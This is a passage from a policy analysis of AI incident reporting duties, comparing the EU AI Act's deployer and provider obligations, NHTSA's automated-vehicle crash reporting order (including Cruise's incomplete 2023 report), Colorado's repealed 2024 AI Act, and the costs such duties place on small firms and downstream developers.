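One product can involve both regimes. Suppose the Dutch company built its hiring tool on another company's frontier model, and the model scores CVs lower when they mention a disability. The Dutch company must report to the national authority, but neither Article 26(5) nor Article 73 requires anyone to tell the model's developer. Other hiring tools built on the same model would keep making the same mistake. Contracts might fill this gap, since Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider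 needs. *The Law of Stop* notes that this clause concerns compliance with the Act and does not cover what the parties owe each other in an emergency.

If the same company makes both the model and the hiring tool, under the Omnibus it reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that Article 73's graduated deadlines and fines still apply to these reports. The AI Office then forwards the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

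This could send the provider's and deployer's accounts of one incident to different national authorities. Independent deployers remain under national supervision, so a Polish employer would presumably inform the Polish authority. An American provider with a representative in Ireland would inform the AI Office, which would inform the Irish authority. The Commission should receive both accounts, because national authorities must notify it of serious incidents, but someone there would have to recognize that they describe the same incident.

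### Telling the provider first

The order in Article 26(5) makes sense because the provider knows which version of the tool the retailer was using and how the tool weighs a gap in employment. The provider can tell a software fault from a setting that the retailer chose badly, and it can fix the fault for every customer at once. A retailer's report to the authority might contain little more than two rejection rates.

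The Act also requires deployers to inform the authority directly, which makes it stronger than the hypothetical arrangement in which deployers told only developers and 84 incidents were lost. But because deployers inform the provider first, incidents could still be lost if deployers assume their job is done once the provider has answered. This seems fairly likely, since a personnel manager will see the software company as the expert and the regulator as a source of trouble.

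The order can also add delay, because the authority's seven days to act run from the provider's report under Article 73(1), not from the deployer's notice under Article 26(5). In the hiring case, the German authority might hear from the retailer on day 1, but if the provider uses all of its 15 days, the authority does not have to act until day 23. It can act earlier under its general powers, though a busy authority may prefer to wait for the provider's fuller report.

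A more serious worry is that the provider, which gives the fuller account, has an interest in what it concludes. It judges whether its tool probably caused the harm. It may also argue that the customer was at fault, and the European Commission's draft would exclude incidents that result from wrong and unexpected use. A provider that blames the retailer's settings avoids a report, a recall and questions from its other customers. According to *The Law of Stop*, banks, hospitals and airlines often meet AI incidents before the provider does, yet they depend on it more than earlier deployers depended on manufacturers. An airline can use its own engineers and flight data to challenge an aircraft maker, but a deployer of AI cannot inspect the model, and regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate one.

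The deployer also has an interest in how the incident is explained. The retailer has turned away 38 disabled people and may face claims from all of them, so it has reason to blame the software or say nothing. An authority that hears from only one company will get a slanted account. It is more likely to work out what happened if it receives both accounts before the companies have had time to agree on one.

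### Notifying the provider and the authority together

It therefore makes sense to drop the word "first", as *The Law of Stop* proposes, and have deployers notify the provider and the authority at the same time. This would add very little work, since the deployer already has to write to both and could send them the same message. The authority could then tell the provider to preserve its logs before anyone updates the tool. It would also know when the provider learned of the incident, and so when the 15 days end. Under the present order, it can work out these dates only if the deployer remembers to send the second notice.

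One objection to simultaneous notice is that authorities would receive more false alarms. Providers can often clear up a misunderstanding in an afternoon, such as a retailer misreading the tool's scores, but the authority would already have opened a file. If several hundred customers reported the same fault in the same week, the authority would have several hundred files. The Commission's draft guidance reflects this concern, because it justifies the "large scale" test partly as a filter.

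Another objection is that if telling the provider also meant telling the regulator, some employers would tell neither. An employer may be willing to phone its software provider about odd results but unwilling to tell a regulator that it may have broken discrimination law. The provider would then lose the information it needs to fix the tool. Legislators could reduce this risk by limiting how authorities may use a deployer's notice against the deployer, though applicants with a claim might object.

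Both objections have some merit, but they apply mainly to telling the authority at all, which the Act already requires. Simultaneous notice would reach the authority only a day or so earlier, and the extra false alarms would be those the provider would have cleared up within that day. On balance the proposal seems right, although it would achieve more if the deployer's notice also started the authority's seven days, because otherwise the authority would have no duty to act sooner.

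### The guidance is still a draft

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), invited comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have published one, so both 24-hour periods for deployers remain proposals.

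The consultation asked especially for views on how the rules interact with other reporting regimes. The draft covers deployers' duties in two short paragraphs. DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of vague or undefined terms in the definition of a serious incident. This criticism matters to deployers, though it is not specifically about them, because Article 26(5) depends on their recognising a serious incident, usually without a compliance department that specialises in AI.

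The consultation form had an extremely short character limit, so Pandit (2025) published an expanded version of the response from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, as *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance*. The unfinished lists in the draft guidance suggest that the Commission hoped for help with the details, and a longer form might have brought it more help.

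### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The EU published the Digital Omnibus on 24 July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates its entry into force to 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. The new dates are:

| Rule | Applies from |
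|---|---|
| Article 55 (most capable general-purpose models) | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Article 73 (provider's reports) | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Article 26(5), for listed uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(5), for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 26 and 73 apply from different dates because the European Parliament and Council postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Article 26. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, providers have had to report serious incidents since then, but deployers do not yet have to inform providers of them. It seems unintended, but the EU would then have a developer-only law for high-risk systems for sixteen months.

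Article 73 probably has no practical effect yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among the postponed sections, so until December 2027 providers arguably have no high-risk systems to report on. Under Article 111(2), which the Omnibus also rewrote, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Almost any system that could cause an incident today is already on the market. A cautious provider might still report a death, but an authority would struggle to fine one that did not. Of the Act's two designs, only the developer-only one in Article 55 is clearly in effect now.

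The exemption for older systems will continue after the postponement ends. If the Dutch company launched its hiring tool in 2025 and never changed the design significantly, neither it nor the retailer would have to report anything in 2028 or later. The company could also keep selling the tool to new customers, because the Omnibus exempts every unit of a type and model that was lawfully on the market before the deadline. Software changes often, so many systems will lose the exemption within a few years, depending on what the authorities count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

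## The US crash reporting order for automated vehicles: manufacturers and operators

The EU has postponed its duties on most deployers until December 2027, but the United States has required some deployers to report AI incidents since June 2021. That month, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, ordered carmakers, their suppliers and robotaxi companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Companies have since filed thousands of reports under this order, Standing General Order 2021-01, so there is much better evidence on how it works than on how SB 53 or the EU AI Act works.

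### The companies on the list

NHTSA issued the order, and amended it three times, under an existing statute that lets it require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation.

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with it. There were 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Some, like Honda and Ford, make vehicles. Others make equipment, which includes software, so the chip company Nvidia is on the list. Operators run vehicles with an automated driving system on public roads. Waymo builds its own driving system and runs robotaxis, so it is both a manufacturer and an operator.

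An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in certain conditions. Driver assistance, or "Level 2", steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to watch the road the whole time. Tesla's Full Self-Driving counts as driver assistance in customers' cars, despite its name.

Only a company running an automated driving system can be an operator. The owner of a car with driver assistance therefore has no duty to report. Neither does a delivery firm that buys vans with driver assistance, although the firm is a deployer in the ordinary sense. The order is deployer-inclusive for automated driving and developer-only for driver assistance. This allows a rough comparison of the two designs under one regulator, though the technology also differs.

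### Which crashes companies must report

The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes suddenly and the car behind swerves into a cyclist. Near-misses do not count, so a robotaxi that runs a red light without any crash resulting does not trigger a report.

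The system must have been on at some point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. This window covers crashes in which the driver took over at the last moment. The deadline then depends on the outcome:

| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
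| A tow truck removes a vehicle | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The company does not have to decide whether its system caused the crash. If a drunk driver runs into a waiting robotaxi and an airbag opens, the operator must report it. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed 1,493 crashes for NHTSA and found that the automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of the crashes that happened with its system on.

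The order's 30-second window leaves much less room for dispute than the EU AI Act's test of probable cause. But it also produces many reports on crashes that were someone else's fault, and NHTSA has to sort through them.

### When a company has notice

The deadlines start when a company has notice of a crash. Under the order, notice can come from any source and in any form, including vehicle data, a customer's complaint, a newspaper article or a lawsuit. A company has notice even if it has not checked whether the allegation is true.

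Suppose a privately owned car crashes on 3 March and its airbags deploy, but the car sends no data to its maker. On 1 September the maker receives a letter from the owner's lawyer alleging that driver assistance was on. A report filed by 6 September, five days after the letter and six months after the crash, would be on time.

Under SB 53, a developer could argue that receiving an unverified complaint does not count as discovering an incident, but a carmaker can't make that argument under the NHTSA order.

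The order does not require companies to look for crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a guide to the data, explains that a company must update its report if it receives new information but need not take steps to gather more. A carmaker that collects no crash data from its cars therefore does not violate the order and will have fewer crashes to report. It is unclear whether any carmaker has avoided collecting data for this reason, since data links also cost money and raise privacy concerns.

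### How companies learn of crashes

A robotaxi operator usually learns of a crash almost immediately because its vehicles carry cameras and other sensors and stay in contact with its staff, who have to send help or a tow truck. NHTSA therefore expects reports on automated driving to be prompt and detailed.

Company employees witness a shrinking share of these crashes. In Wiacek's data, the share of crashes in which the vehicle had no safety driver rose from 5% in 2021 to 89% in the first half of 2025. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied reports filed up to the summer of 2026 and found that about half of the driverless vehicles had nobody in them when they crashed. After a crash like that, the operator has the sensor recordings, but everyone else has to rely on what other road users, bystanders or the police saw.

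The maker of a private car may know much less. Some cars report an airbag deployment to the maker within moments. Others send little or nothing, and the maker may not learn of a crash unless the owner complains. Even then, the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on.

In early 2024, two Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles an hour, one in Texas and one in Pennsylvania, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of NHTSA, reported on the crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It found that Ford's remote data did not include airbag deployments and that manufacturers were slow to learn of such crashes. Manufacturers also differed in how many incidents they reported and in where their information came from. The board concluded that NHTSA's data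 are probably incomplete. If carmakers can be slow to learn of fatal crashes, they probably miss many in which an airbag deployed but no one was seriously hurt.

The latest published breakdown of how companies learned of crashes appears to date from 2022. Of the 392 driver-assistance crashes in NHTSA's first release, companies learned of 258 through vehicle data and 139 through complaints or claims, according to the Australian car site CarExpert. The total exceeds 392, presumably because a report can name several sources. For automated driving, NHTSA said at the time that field reports were the second-largest source. Field reports may matter less now that few of these vehicles have a safety driver.

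These differences distort any comparison between carmakers. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. One receives data from almost all its cars and learns of 90 crashes, while the other relies on complaints and learns of 20. The first would look more than four times as dangerous in the public figures, only because it learned of more of its crashes.

### Counts by company

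Tesla reports far more driver-assistance crashes than any other company. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) counted 3,763 Tesla crashes in NHTSA's files as of July 2026, about 85% of the industry's total. Automotive Fleet reported that Tesla's share was nearly 70% in the 2022 release, where Honda was next with 90 crashes and Subaru had 10.

Waymo has a similar lead in driverless crashes, accounting for 79% of those from 2021 to 2024 in Jang's data. Tesla's robotaxi service is much newer, and its count was still small in early 2026, when CBS News published *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

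| Company | System | Reported crashes | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Driver assistance | 3,763 | Up to July 2026 |
| All other carmakers | Driver assistance | About 660 | Up to July 2026 |
| Waymo | Automated, no driver on board | 455 | 2021 to 2024 |
| All other companies | Automated, no driver on board | 121 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Tesla | Automated, Austin robotaxis | 14 | 2025 to early 2026 |

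NHTSA warns against treating these numbers as a measure of safety. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. Tesla's high count could reflect better data links, more driving with the system on, a worse system, or some mix of these, and the reports alone do not show which. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out the same difficulty with robotaxis, although Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

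In 2026, several commenters asked NHTSA to change what it collects, and mileage was among the additions it rejected. In its paperwork filing, NHTSA describes the order as a way to detect defects early, not to compare systems, and notes that it can demand mileage when it investigates a company. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) draws the same distinction. Leaving out mileage is reasonable for a regulator that can ask companies follow-up questions, but car buyers don't have that option.

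Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Electrek found that Tesla had withheld the written account in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. NHTSA can still use Tesla's accounts to look for defects, but other carmakers and outside researchers cannot learn from them.

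### What reporting costs

NHTSA estimates that 110 companies will file 9,574 reports a year. It expects the reports to take 19,208 hours and cost about $2.4 million, or two hours and about $253 a report. Each report would take an engineer an hour, and a lawyer and two managers 20 minutes each. The average company would spend about $22,000 a year.

For driver assistance, NHTSA expects 3,704 initial reports a year from 43 manufacturers, or about 86 each. That average is misleading because Tesla files most of the reports. If Tesla kept its 85% share, the other 42 manufacturers would file an average of about 13 reports a year, at a cost of about $3,300 each.

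The total may also be too high. NHTSA expects 5,425 new reports on automated driving every year, but Jang found 3,773 filings, including updates, from 2021 to August 2026. Robotaxi fleets are growing quickly, but they would have to grow very fast for reports to reach the forecast soon. Some commenters questioned the burden estimates, and NHTSA acknowledged that some crashes take longer to write up than others.

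These figures leave out the cost of detecting crashes. NHTSA assumes that companies running automated vehicles would monitor every crash anyway, so the order adds only paperwork. This helps explain why a report costs $253 here but thousands of dollars in the hypothetical example of a thousand incidents, where companies also had to pay to detect the incidents.

### What the 2025 amendment cut

NHTSA's previous estimate was 31,319 hours a year, so the new one is 39% lower. Part of the drop reflects companies' growing experience with the form, and part comes from the 2025 amendment. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a longer document behind the same filing, explains most of the changes:

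| Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Report the most serious crashes within one day and update after ten | Report within five days and update only if there is news | Companies needed staff on call every weekend, while NHTSA often took days to follow up |
| Report every automated-driving crash | Leave out minor damage when another vehicle hit the automated one | Minor collisions rarely gave NHTSA anything to act on |
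| File a report each month even if nothing has happened | File only when there is a crash to report | The empty reports were unnecessary |
| Report driver-assistance crashes that end in a tow | Report them only if another criterion applies | NHTSA wanted to focus on crashes that had informed its investigations |

Most of these cuts seem sensible, since NHTSA had received reports for four years and could tell which ones it used. Ending one-day reports is more debatable. NHTSA says it can accept the delay partly because most companies contact it directly after a notable crash, but early warning then depends on what a company chooses to tell it.

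The amendment also ended most double reporting. Until 2025, a vehicle's maker, its operator and the supplier of its driving system might all have had to report the same crash. In Jang's data, 3,031 reports on automated driving describe 2,668 separate crashes, so about 12% were repeats. Most of the repeats came from Cruise and its owner, General Motors, or from Waymo and Transdev, a transport contractor. At $253 each, the 363 repeats would have cost the companies about $92,000. NHTSA found that they added little to its investigations and sometimes made it unclear whether a crash was new. One report is now enough unless another company has materially different information. A second report is most useful when the two companies have different interests, unlike a parent and its subsidiary, but the companies now judge for themselves whether they have anything different to add.

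### Cruise's missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise detected the crash easily and had video from the vehicle. It sent NHTSA a first report the next day and another ten days later, but neither mentioned that the car had dragged the woman. The dragging was the strongest evidence of a fault in Cruise's software. An ordinary driver might also have been unable to avoid a person thrown into the lane, but would probably not have driven on with her under the car.

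Cruise met officials the day after the crash and later said it had shown them the full video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw ended when the robotaxi first stopped. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency, obtained the full video in mid-October, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports. That November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. The order now allows penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the current daily maximum, a single violation would take about 54 days to reach the $1.5 million that Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA.

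Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. The company had for a while seemed about even with Waymo, according to CleanTechnica's *How Many Robotaxis Are Crashing?* (2025), but the accident led it to shut down its robotaxi service. A company that fears losing its licence has a strong reason to leave out the worst facts, and the reduced penalty for confessing proposed in the theory of self-reporting would have done little to change that. But the same threat may make the next operator more careful to report everything, after seeing what happened to Cruise. Regulators have no comparable threat against most deployers of AI, because hospitals do not need a special permit to use an AI scribe, and retailers do not need one to use a hiring tool.

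In this case, Cruise was plainly the party that could most easily detect what had happened, yet the authorities still needed someone else to tell them. Requiring General Motors to report as well would probably not have helped, since it owned Cruise. People with no stake in the company, such as the pedestrian and any witnesses, had no formal role in the reporting.

Smaller omissions from the written accounts are common. Most are probably innocent, since the form has separate boxes for facts such as injuries. Jang found that at least 18 of the accounts of 241 crashes with a recorded injury did not mention the injury. At least 20 of the accounts of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment did not mention the airbag. The accounts also tend to favour the operator. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but a language model given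 only the operator's account identified the automated vehicle as the striking party in only seven of them.

In 2026, some commenters asked NHTSA to require independent verification of reports. NHTSA refused because checking facts first would delay the reports and add to their cost. Instead, it compares the reports with police reports, news coverage and complaints, and investigates cases that look serious.

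### What carries over to other AI

NHTSA's order names each company that must report, so those companies know it applies to them. A software firm that fine-tunes a frontier model, by contrast, may need a lawyer to tell it whether SB 53 applies. NHTSA can also add new companies or excuse those that have stopped making these systems. Naming companies individually suits a regulator that deals with about a hundred of them, such as frontier developers or makers of AI medical devices. It would not work for the many thousands of employers that use hiring software, unless the regulator named only the largest.

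Clearly defined events can also trigger reports for at least some other uses of AI. A manager who knows nothing about machine learning can tell whether an airbag opened. A legislature could write a similar rule for AI that controls machinery, requiring a report whenever someone is injured within 30 seconds of a command from the system and needs hospital treatment. The warehouse company whose forklift crushed a worker's foot would know at once that it had to report, without having to decide whether it had lost control of its AI agent.

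An equivalent of a crash is harder to find for a hiring tool. The law could require a report whenever the tool rejects disabled applicants at twice the rate of others. That event is clear in principle, but nobody sees it happen, so the law would also have to require someone to calculate the rates.

NHTSA's broad definition of notice would also cause problems if applied beyond car crashes. Crashes are limited in number, and an allegation that one happened is fairly easy to check. If every complaint about a chatbot counted as notice of an incident, a developer with hundreds of millions of users would have to report more complaints than the authority could read. The definition would be less likely to cause this problem if it covered only narrow events, such as an allegation that someone went to hospital.

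The largest difference is that crashes are visible. They leave damaged vehicles, injured people and often a police report or an insurance claim, any of which may expose a company that fails to report. An AI scribe that drops the word "null" still produces a fluent letter, and a rejected applicant receives the same email as everyone else who was rejected, so a company that hides such an incident is much less likely to be exposed.

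Even on the road, the involvement of AI can be invisible. Someone who sees a private car crash can't tell whether driver assistance was on 20 seconds earlier. The NTSB found that, without federal requirements to record this, information about such crashes remains inconsistent and hard for police, investigators and even carmakers to obtain. The same gap exists for most other AI, and closing it need not be expensive. If hospital software marked every letter drafted by an AI scribe, a doctor who found an error would at least know that the scribe might have caused it.

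## Small firms: Colorado's duty on deployers, exemptions and the cost of reporting

NHTSA's order binds about a hundred companies that make or run vehicles. A reporting duty on everyone who uses AI to hire staff, approve loans or choose tenants would bind thousands of firms, many of which have no lawyer or engineer. Colorado enacted such a duty in 2024 and repealed it in 2026 before anyone had enforced it.

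### What the 2024 Act required

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people's jobs, homes, loans, education, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The bill required a notice after "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a characteristic such as race, age or disability. Discrimination against one person was enough, whereas the European Commission's draft guidance would require large-scale interference with rights.

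If a deployer discovered that its system had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to notify the state's attorney general. A developer had to warn both the attorney general and every deployer it knew of within 90 days of finding through its own testing that the system had probably caused discrimination, or of receiving a credible report from a deployer. If a hiring tool marked down disabled applicants at one retailer, the developer's warning would also have reached the tool's other customers.

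But the Act did not require deployers to send developers any such report. A deployer could notify the attorney general without telling the developer, which might then never have learned of the problem or warned anyone else.

### The exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees could be exempt from running a risk management programme, assessing and reviewing each system, and publishing a statement about the systems they used. They still had to notify the attorney general of discrimination, tell people that they were using AI, and explain any unfavourable decision to the person affected.

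To qualify for the exemption, a firm had to stay under the headcount limit and give consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied. It also could not train the system on its own data or use it for purposes the developer had not disclosed. The exemption did not mention affiliates, so a small subsidiary of a large company might have qualified.

One of the waived duties was a yearly review to check that the system was not discriminating. For example, a Denver property management firm with 20 employees that used an AI tool to screen tenants would have had to report any discrimination it discovered, but would not have had to look for it. This kept costs down but left the firm with an incentive not to look.

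That incentive would have been strong, because the definition covered only unlawful treatment, so sending a notice came close to admitting that the firm had broken the law. The attorney general could have asked whether the firm had taken reasonable care, and a rejected tenant could have sued under existing discrimination law. The Act exempted impact assessments from public records requests, but not notices of discrimination. It offered a defence to firms that found and fixed their own violations, but only if they also followed a recognised risk management framework. Small firms had no duty to run a risk management programme, so many would probably not have had this defence.

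### Delay, a lawsuit and repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 Act despite reservations, and attempts to amend it in the regular session of 2025 failed, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). One of the proposals would have removed the notices to the attorney general. The Act then changed as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | A special session delays the Act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. |
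| 24 April 2026 | The US Justice Department files a complaint against the Act, alongside a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. |
| 27 April 2026 | A federal court bars the attorney general from enforcing the Act, or any law amending it, until the state has written its rules and the court has ruled. |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs a replacement, SB 26-189. |
| 1 January 2027 | The replacement takes effect. |

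Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the 2024 Act only from 1 January 2027, so on a literal reading the Act's duties began on 30 June 2026 and will last six months. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) concluded that the Act would not take effect, and in November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, described it as "never implemented". As of December 2026, the difference hardly matters in practice, because only the attorney general can enforce the Act and the court has barred enforcement for now.

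Colorado's new AI law does not require anyone to notify the attorney general of discrimination. Only the 2024 version required this of deployers as well as developers.

Small-business objections are hard to identify as a separate cause of the repeal. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to broader worries about overregulation, including federal pressure on state AI laws and the EU's own delays, which led to a bipartisan committee whose report recommended the changes. The Justice Department called the Act unduly burdensome, as McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* describes, but also objected that it compelled speech and made companies take race and sex into account. The Act's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that the original law was "pretty aggressive". None of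 these accounts singles out firms with fewer than 50 employees, which were already exempt from some of the heaviest duties.

### What small firms gained from the repeal

SB 26-189 drops the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments. This most benefits larger deployers and small ones that did not meet all the conditions of the old exemption.

The new law has no exemption by number of employees. The 20-person property manager will have to tell applicants that it uses a screening tool, and explain the tool's role within 30 days to anyone it turns down because of a decision the tool materially influenced. If it turns down 200 such applicants in a year, it will have to send 200 explanations. Under the repealed law, it might have had to notify the attorney general of discrimination once in many years. The repeal therefore removed one of the duties that required the least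 paperwork from small firms and kept one that requires more. The legal risk of notifying the attorney general was a much better reason for small firms to dislike that duty.

Other parts of the new law should make AI failures easier to trace. Developers must tell deployers about material updates, so a deployer is more likely to know when its tool has changed. A rejected applicant can ask for the name, version and developer of the system. Applicants who suspect discrimination can complain to the attorney general, but the law does not require deployers to report discrimination they discover.

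### The cost of being ready and the cost of a report

The fixed costs of a reporting duty include legal advice, staff training and any monitoring. The cost of each report is mostly the time spent writing it, plus any legal trouble that follows.

Fixed costs weigh much more heavily on small firms. In a hypothetical example, the property manager spends $2,000 a year on staying ready to report and has one reportable incident every 20 years. That comes to $40,000 in readiness costs per incident, plus perhaps $250 for the report, close to NHTSA's estimate for a crash report. A bank that spends $50,000 a year and has 20 incidents a year spends only $2,500 on readiness per incident. A shorter form would barely help the property manager, since readiness makes up more than 99% of its cost.

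Estimates of these fixed costs are scarce. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that complying would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000. Checking compliance could cost the supplier another €3,000 to €7,500. Users of such systems would spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. None of these figures covers incident reporting alone. The oversight figure is the most relevant to deployers, because the employee who oversees a system is also likely to notice when it fails. But if a law already requires oversight, a reporting duty adds only part of that cost.

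Colorado has published even less. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) puts the state's own cost at $56,286, mostly for a part-time lawyer to write the rules, but does not estimate firms' costs. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a US Chamber of Commerce submission, complains that the state has provided no quantitative analysis of what compliance will cost firms. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants at least another year before the rules apply, but it is right about this. Without such figures, neither side can show whether a firm with 20 employees can afford the duties.

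The state also budgeted nothing for its agencies to carry out the 2024 Act, so it is unclear who would have read the notices. It set aside no money because it assumed at the time that the Act would not apply to its own computer systems.

Small firms also lack data, and no amount of spending can supply it. Suppose the property manager's tool rejects 30% of applicants in general but 60% of disabled applicants. Five applicants a year tell the firm that they are disabled, and the tool rejects three. A fair tool that rejected 30% of everyone would still reject at least three out of five about 16% of the time, so the firm could not tell bias from chance. If the developer had 1,000 similar customers and they shared their data, it could compare results for 5,000 disabled applicants, and the difference would be obvious.

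### Yearly counts and existing channels

A law can require regular summary reports, so that companies don't have to decide whether to report each incident. California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. It applies to any company that makes one available to users in the state, regardless of the company's size or who trained the underlying model. Starting in July 2027, these companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts.

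For a two-person startup that builds an AI companion on another company's model, almost all the cost of reporting is fixed. The startup has to build tools that detect suicidal thoughts and count referrals, and it must measure those thoughts with evidence-based methods, which could be hard without expert help. After that, each additional referral costs almost nothing to count. The law also puts the duty on the company that runs the conversations, which is better placed to report than a model developer that may not keep the logs.

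But a yearly count of referrals is a poor substitute for incident reports. If a chatbot misses the signs that a user is suicidal, it makes no referral and the failure does not appear in the count. A high number could mean that the company has many vulnerable users or that its detection works well. The count helps the state see how common crises are, but not why a particular chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves.

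South Korea's guidelines for the financial sector reduce the fixed cost differently. Financial firms report AI incidents through a channel they already use, so even a small lender does not have to find out which office to contact or learn a new system. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that reporting duties in the places it studied tend to use channels set up for other regulatory regimes.

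Reporting AI incidents through an existing supervisor works only for firms that already have one. A small lender does, but a typical property manager does not, and the startup that sold the lender its credit-scoring model may not either. Supervisors also have their own priorities, so a financial supervisor may notice that a faulty model threatens a bank's solvency sooner than it notices the same model making mistakes at hospitals.

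### Firms that modify someone else's model

Many small firms are "downstream developers", companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify a model that another company built. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines such companies. The software firm behind an AI scribe is one, but the hospital that buys the scribe is not, so the paper's arguments apply only partly to deployers.

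The case for regulating these firms is that they can undo the original developer's safety work. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the cost of the original training, yet it can remove a model's safeguards or make it much more capable. Safeguards can also weaken by accident, since one study that Williams and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training. If the law binds only the original developer, the authority may be unable to act against the firm that made the dangerous change. Regulators would also learn from light duties who these firms are and what risks they create.

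However, very many firms modify AI models developed by others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Regulation tends to cost small firms proportionately more, so some might leave the market, which would help the largest companies. Others might ignore rules they could not afford to follow, especially if they expected no one to check. A firm that modifies a model through its developer's servers may also not know enough about the original to recognise a new risk.

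Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers, and adding duties on downstream developers only if modified models still cause enough harm to justify them. These added duties would apply only to firms that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly change its safeguards significantly or have other reason to think they have created an unacceptable risk.

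This plan is cautious, but it depends on evidence that may never become available. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples of harm from modified models, and suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. If no one has to report such incidents, verifiable examples will stay scarce even if the harm is common. A duty to report is therefore worth considering before heavier duties, such as safety testing, because it would help show whether they are necessary. The options Williams and colleagues list include having downstream developers monitor and record incidents and report them to the original developer.

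### Four ways to lighten the load

A legislature that wants to bind deployers without overwhelming small ones has four main options:

| Option | What a small firm saves | Incidents the authority loses |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt small firms | Everything | Any incident that only a small firm knows about, however serious |
| Exempt some uses | Everything, if its use is not on the list | Harm from uses that legislators left off the list |
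| Exempt less severe events | The cost of most reports, and monitoring if severe events are obvious | Minor harm and near-misses, including early signs of a common fault |
| Require notice only to the developer | Dealing with the authority | Incidents that the developer does not pass on |

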